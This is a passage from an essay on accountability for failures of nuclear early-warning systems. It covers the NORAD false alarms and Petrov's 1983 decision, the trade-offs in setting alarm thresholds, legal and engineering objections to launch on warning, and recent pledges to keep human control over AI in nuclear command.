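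There was more accountability for these failures than there has been for many wrongful strikes. The chairman of a House committee asked GAO to investigate, two senators wrote their own report, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown had to explain the alarms to Carter. According to the National Security Archive, Brown called the situation "very serious". In a memo quoted by Time, he told Carter that the automated system might occasionally mislead people, but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. He could reasonably say that officers had caught every error so far, but he could not have known that there was no chance of such action.

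The scrutiny focused on organisations rather than individuals. In explaining the alarms, GAO didn't name any engineer, officer or company as at fault. Yet many people had seen that the project was in trouble. NORAD's commander had asked three times for the program office to move near his headquarters so that someone could supervise the contractors closely. In 1977 an Air Force review recommended putting one manager in charge of all the contracts, but the office responsible refused. GAO had also warned about the computers, but it records that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the false alarm showing 1,400 missiles.

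GAO traced the November and June alarms to faulty procedures and missing software checks, not to those decisions. It held the divided management responsible for delays and poor performance. A single manager might have noticed the missing check, though nobody has shown that one would have. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found in 1985 that false events were still occurring after the repairs.

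An opinion article by Warrior Maven argues that people exaggerate how close these alarms came to war. It points out that no one had ever called a missile attack conference, the next step after a threat assessment conference. This is fair evidence that the officers did well, but much weaker evidence that the designers did, because they had left the officers to catch mistakes that a few lines of code could have stopped.

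### Petrov and the satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when new early-warning satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov, who had to judge the warning almost alone, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that ground radars had detected nothing. He was also an engineer who had worked on the system and knew it had gone into service with faults. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

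Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm. By his account, they couldn't reward him without punishing the influential scientists who had designed the satellite system. His account is the only evidence of their motive, but if it is true, the case is an unusually pure example of a moral crumple zone, because the operator took the blame for a design failure after preventing the accident.

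*AI In The Line Of Fire* cites the alarms of 1979 and 1983 as evidence that human judgement is irreplaceable, and suggests that they might have ended tragically if AI had been in charge. The outcome would have depended on the AI. A simple program that refused to confirm an attack until radar agreed with the satellites would have waited, as Petrov did in 1983. It would have been harder to program his suspicion that the designers had made a mistake nobody had thought of yet. He suspected this partly because he knew how the system had been built, which most operators don't know.

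### What an alarm is worth

Petrov's reasoning began with how unlikely an attack was, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, and the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. Over 100 million days, we should expect 100 attacks and about 1,000 false alarms. The system will detect 99 of the attacks, so 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, will be real.

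The developer can make the program more or less sensitive.

| Setting | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99.9% | 1 day in 1,000 (about every 3 years) | 0.1% |
| Medium | 99% | 1 day in 100,000 (about every 270 years) | 9% |
| Strict | 90% | 1 day in 1,000,000 (about every 2,700 years) | 47% |

Moving from the medium setting to the strict one removes nine in ten false alarms, but the system then misses ten times as many attacks. Engineering skill can't determine which setting is better, because that depends on how bad it would be to miss an attack and how likely a leader is to respond to a false alarm. Whoever chooses the setting therefore makes part of the decision about nuclear war, while the president sees only that the alarm has gone off.

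People check alarms before they reach a president, which makes a sensitive threshold much less dangerous. In the 18 months to June 1980, NORAD's sensors prompted 3,703 routine conferences, or nearly seven a day. Only five events in that period led to a threat assessment conference, and none went further. But the threshold also determines how many reports the staff have to deal with, and officers who dismiss seven alarms a day may get used to dismissing them. Human checks also did not stop Strategic Air Command from telling its bomber crews to start their engines in June 1980, less than two minutes after a false number appeared on its display.

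The American rule of waiting for two different kinds of sensor to report an attack is a better safeguard. If two independent systems both have the medium setting, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days. Both will detect an attack 98 per cent of the time, so 99.99 per cent of double alarms will be real. But if one false alarm in 100 comes from a computer that handles the data from both, there will be a false double alarm once in 10 million days, and only 91 per cent of double alarms will be real. In November 1979 and June 1980 the faults were in NORAD's central computers, where a second sensor offers little protection unless someone calls the sensor sites directly. The developers of those computers could undo a safeguard that the sensor designers had provided.

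The daily chance of attack also changes. If it rises to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, 99 per cent of alarms at the medium setting are real. The officers would then be right to take an alarm more seriously, but a false alarm would look the same as a real one and be much more dangerous. The crew of the Vincennes were in that position when they expected an attack and heard a climbing airliner reported as descending.

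### Two computer scientists object

In 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger over launch on warning, which means firing missiles after a warning of attack but before the enemy's missiles land. Johnson thought the United States had already given machines too much of the decision to launch. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group of computer scientists worried about nuclear war, backed him. The group had begun as a mailing list at a Xerox laboratory in 1981. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on an earlier American air-defence system.

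Johnson argued that launch on warning took away Congress's power to declare war and unlawfully delegated the president's power to wage war to a computer. At the Ninth Circuit hearing in *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), his lawyer accepted that Congress could solve the first problem by approving the policy, but said it couldn't solve the second. The government's lawyer replied that the question was whether launch on warning belonged in court, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision." He said that a missile from a submarine off Washington might land in three minutes, and that the Constitution couldn't forbid the country to prepare for that.

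One judge put the delegation argument well when he suggested that if a computer could launch the missiles, installing it was itself a decision to go to war should something happen that no leader could control. Another comment from the bench was that every machine makes mistakes, including cars, but this misses the point of Johnson's complaint because a car's mistake doesn't commit the country to a war.

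The court dismissed the suit in November 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts can't give advisory opinions. A lower court had dismissed the case because it raised political issues that judges were not competent to decide.

Declassified records have since weakened the appeals court's reason. In a collection of these records, the National Security Archive (2019) describes launch on warning as a feature of American nuclear strategy since the late 1970s. Johnson apparently lost because the defendant was keeping the evidence he needed secret. The records don't show that he was right about the computer, though, because the president could have had the option of launching on warning and still made the decision himself. A stronger argument available to Johnson was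 that a president with three minutes has no realistic way to disagree with the computer's assessment. But to accept it, a court would have had to decide how many minutes a president needs to make a real decision, and it had no way to do so.

David Parnas, a leading software engineer, had helped invent the practice of building programs out of modules. In 1985 he joined a panel advising on the software for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The panel paid $1,000 a day, but he resigned within weeks and published his reasons.

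Parnas argued that nobody could write reliable software for this job. The programmers wouldn't know what weapons and decoys the Soviet Union would use, and they couldn't test the complete system under realistic conditions before the first real attack. Large programs become reliable after users find the bugs and programmers fix them, but a battle lasting minutes would leave no time for that. The Patriot's corrected software, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack, illustrates this problem.

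Other members of the panel stayed and concluded that the software was feasible if its designers split the system into stations that could fight with little coordination. The proposal had merit because a failure in one station would not bring down the rest, but it did not include a way to test the stations against weapons they had never faced.

Parnas had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work in general, but he thought it was wrong to take money for a system he believed could not be trusted. By contrast, the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed mostly thought that preventing harm was somebody else's job. However, Parnas was a professor with another income. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) recounts that computer workers on defence contracts who joined such protests risked losing their security clearances. CPSR's members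 also disagreed about whether to call these weapons wrong or only unreliable. Unreliability is easier for an engineer to prove, but that objection no longer applies if someone makes the software reliable.

### The promise that humans will decide

The United States and China affirmed on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have promised more broadly to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The 2022 American nuclear posture review contains similar wording.

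The difference matters to developers. A learned program might classify a set of infrared flashes as an attack, and a language model might write the summary that the president reads. If the president, with four minutes to decide, then orders a launch, a human has made the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the order is consistent with the promise by the United States and China. Under the French and British wording, people would also have to control how the flashes are classified and how the summary is written. But a government could claim to satisfy even that wording by having an officer watch the screen, whether or not the officer has any way to check it, and automation bias would probably lead the officer to accept what it shows.

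Congress included a policy in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. This protects the stage where orders go to crews, but it helps much less if a false warning leads a president to give a genuine order.

The broadest text, the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including warning. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. It also recognises that bias can enter through training data and the design of algorithms, and therefore that developers matter. Yet it does not require anyone to name who chose the data, record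 why a threshold was set or let people outside the government examine either.

The UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that all the nuclear-armed states abstained or voted against it. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation said a companion resolution on military AI could lead to centralised global control of an important technology. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the resolution on nuclear command a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear-armed states and others.

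The Assembly also asked meetings of the parties to relevant treaties to develop common understandings. The most obvious candidate was the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, scheduled for New York in April and May 2026. The conference can press governments to explain themselves, but it was never likely to create duties for developers. It works by consensus, so any of the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers can block a text. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea says it has left.

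None of these promises directly covers the developers of warning systems. At most, a state that takes the wider wording seriously would have to control those developers. Meaningful human control would require someone in the chain to understand what the program can do, and that person is very unlikely to be a president.

### Accountability after a nuclear mistake

After the strike on the pipe lorry, a board of inquiry could take months to collect the records and question the product lead. After a nuclear mistake, there might be no board to do this. If the resulting war continued past the first exchange, there might be nobody left to hear the case. Even if it stopped there, the warning centre and its logs would be obvious targets, as would the capital, where the courts and ministries are.

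Punishment could do little to deter such a mistake. An engineer who expects to die in the war that a bug might cause already has the strongest possible reason to avoid the bug, and the prospect of a trial adds nothing. The more realistic danger is that the engineer doesn't believe the bug will ever matter. Accountability for small failures can help, because engineers then have to explain false alarms before a bug causes a war.

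There is no time to question a developer during an alarm. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less. Staff at the warning centre can ring a radar site to ask whether its equipment is working, but they can't ask the developer of a classifier why it has mistaken a cloud for a rocket. The developer has to explain such errors beforehand, in a form an officer can use within a minute.

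Courts might still function after a smaller accident, such as a single launch caused by a false warning. The victims would then face the same obstacles as other families suing military contractors, and some additional ones. The government could claim that the program's code was a state secret, as the Navy did over the weapons on the *Stark*. *Hencely* would help only those who could show that the company had departed from the government's instructions, and they would need the secret documents to show it.

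Section 2783(b) of title 50 of the US Code protects contractors that work on atomic weapons tests. People injured by radiation because of that work must sue the United States instead of the contractor, and the government can use defences that a company wouldn't have. Judge Anderson (1987) dealt with claims of this kind in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation*, and the plaintiffs lost. Because the statute concerns weapons tests, a company that wrote faulty warning software could not rely on it.

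The other protection could cover such a company. Under a 1958 law, the Defense Department can agree to pay a contractor's losses from risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". Its standard clause covers outsiders' claims for death and injury, and the company's legal costs. Victims can still sue, but if they proved that the developer was negligent and received their money, the developer would pay nothing. Misconduct by the company's senior officials limits what the company can recover for its own property and in disputes with the government, but the standard clause still covers victims' claims.

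The government has agreed to bear the cost of a nuclear disaster because no insurer could pay for it, and a careful company might refuse to build safety equipment if a single failure would bankrupt it. However, this means the threat of having to pay compensation does very little to make the developer careful. The government therefore has to do the checking that insurers and opposing lawyers do elsewhere.

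Courts can still decide narrower questions before any harm occurs. Residents of Oregon, for example, challenged the construction of radio towers for a network designed to keep working through nuclear explosions. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), the judges allowed the residents to bring the case because the towers would affect places they lived in or used, but ruled that the Air Force didn't have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war before building them. People who live near a tower can therefore challenge its construction in court, but they have little hope of challenging the program that might send an attack warning through it.

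### The cost of refusing to build

A nuclear warning system stays in use even if a programmer refuses to work on it. NORAD fixed the fault behind the June 1980 false alarms partly by adding programs that compared each outgoing warning with the data it came from. If every competent engineer had refused on principle to write them, the Air Force would have kept using the old system without those checks, and false alarms might have led bomber crews to start their engines more often. *AI In The Line Of Fire* makes a similar point about AI, which might analyse information fast enough to prevent a rash human mistake.

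This is a good argument, and it applies particularly to software that gives people reasons to doubt an alarm. A program that recognises sunlight on clouds could have spared Petrov his decision. An engineer who could write such a program but declines should have a better reason than wanting to avoid complicity. Parnas had a better reason: he thought the missile-defence software could not work and that leaders might be dangerously confident in it. His argument doesn't apply to a modest check that engineers can test on thousands of past false alarms.

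But a system with fewer false alarms can be more dangerous if leaders trust it more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old system gives a president ten false alarms in a century, and that the chance of a launch each time is 1 in 1,000 because everyone distrusts it. The expected number of mistaken launches is 0.01 per century. A better system produces only one false alarm in a century, but the president trusts it enough that the chance of a launch is 1 in 50. The expected number doubles to 0.02. A government might also use the better warning to justify keeping more missiles ready to fire at short notice.

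The developer can't control how much a president trusts the system, so it would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for all the risk that trust creates. But the developer can fairly be held responsible for its sales claims. An engineer who tests the program only on past alarms, and knows that a real attack might look different from all of them, can say so in the manual. If the company's brochure then calls the system 99.99 per cent reliable, the engineer and the company have helped create the trust that makes a false alarm dangerous.
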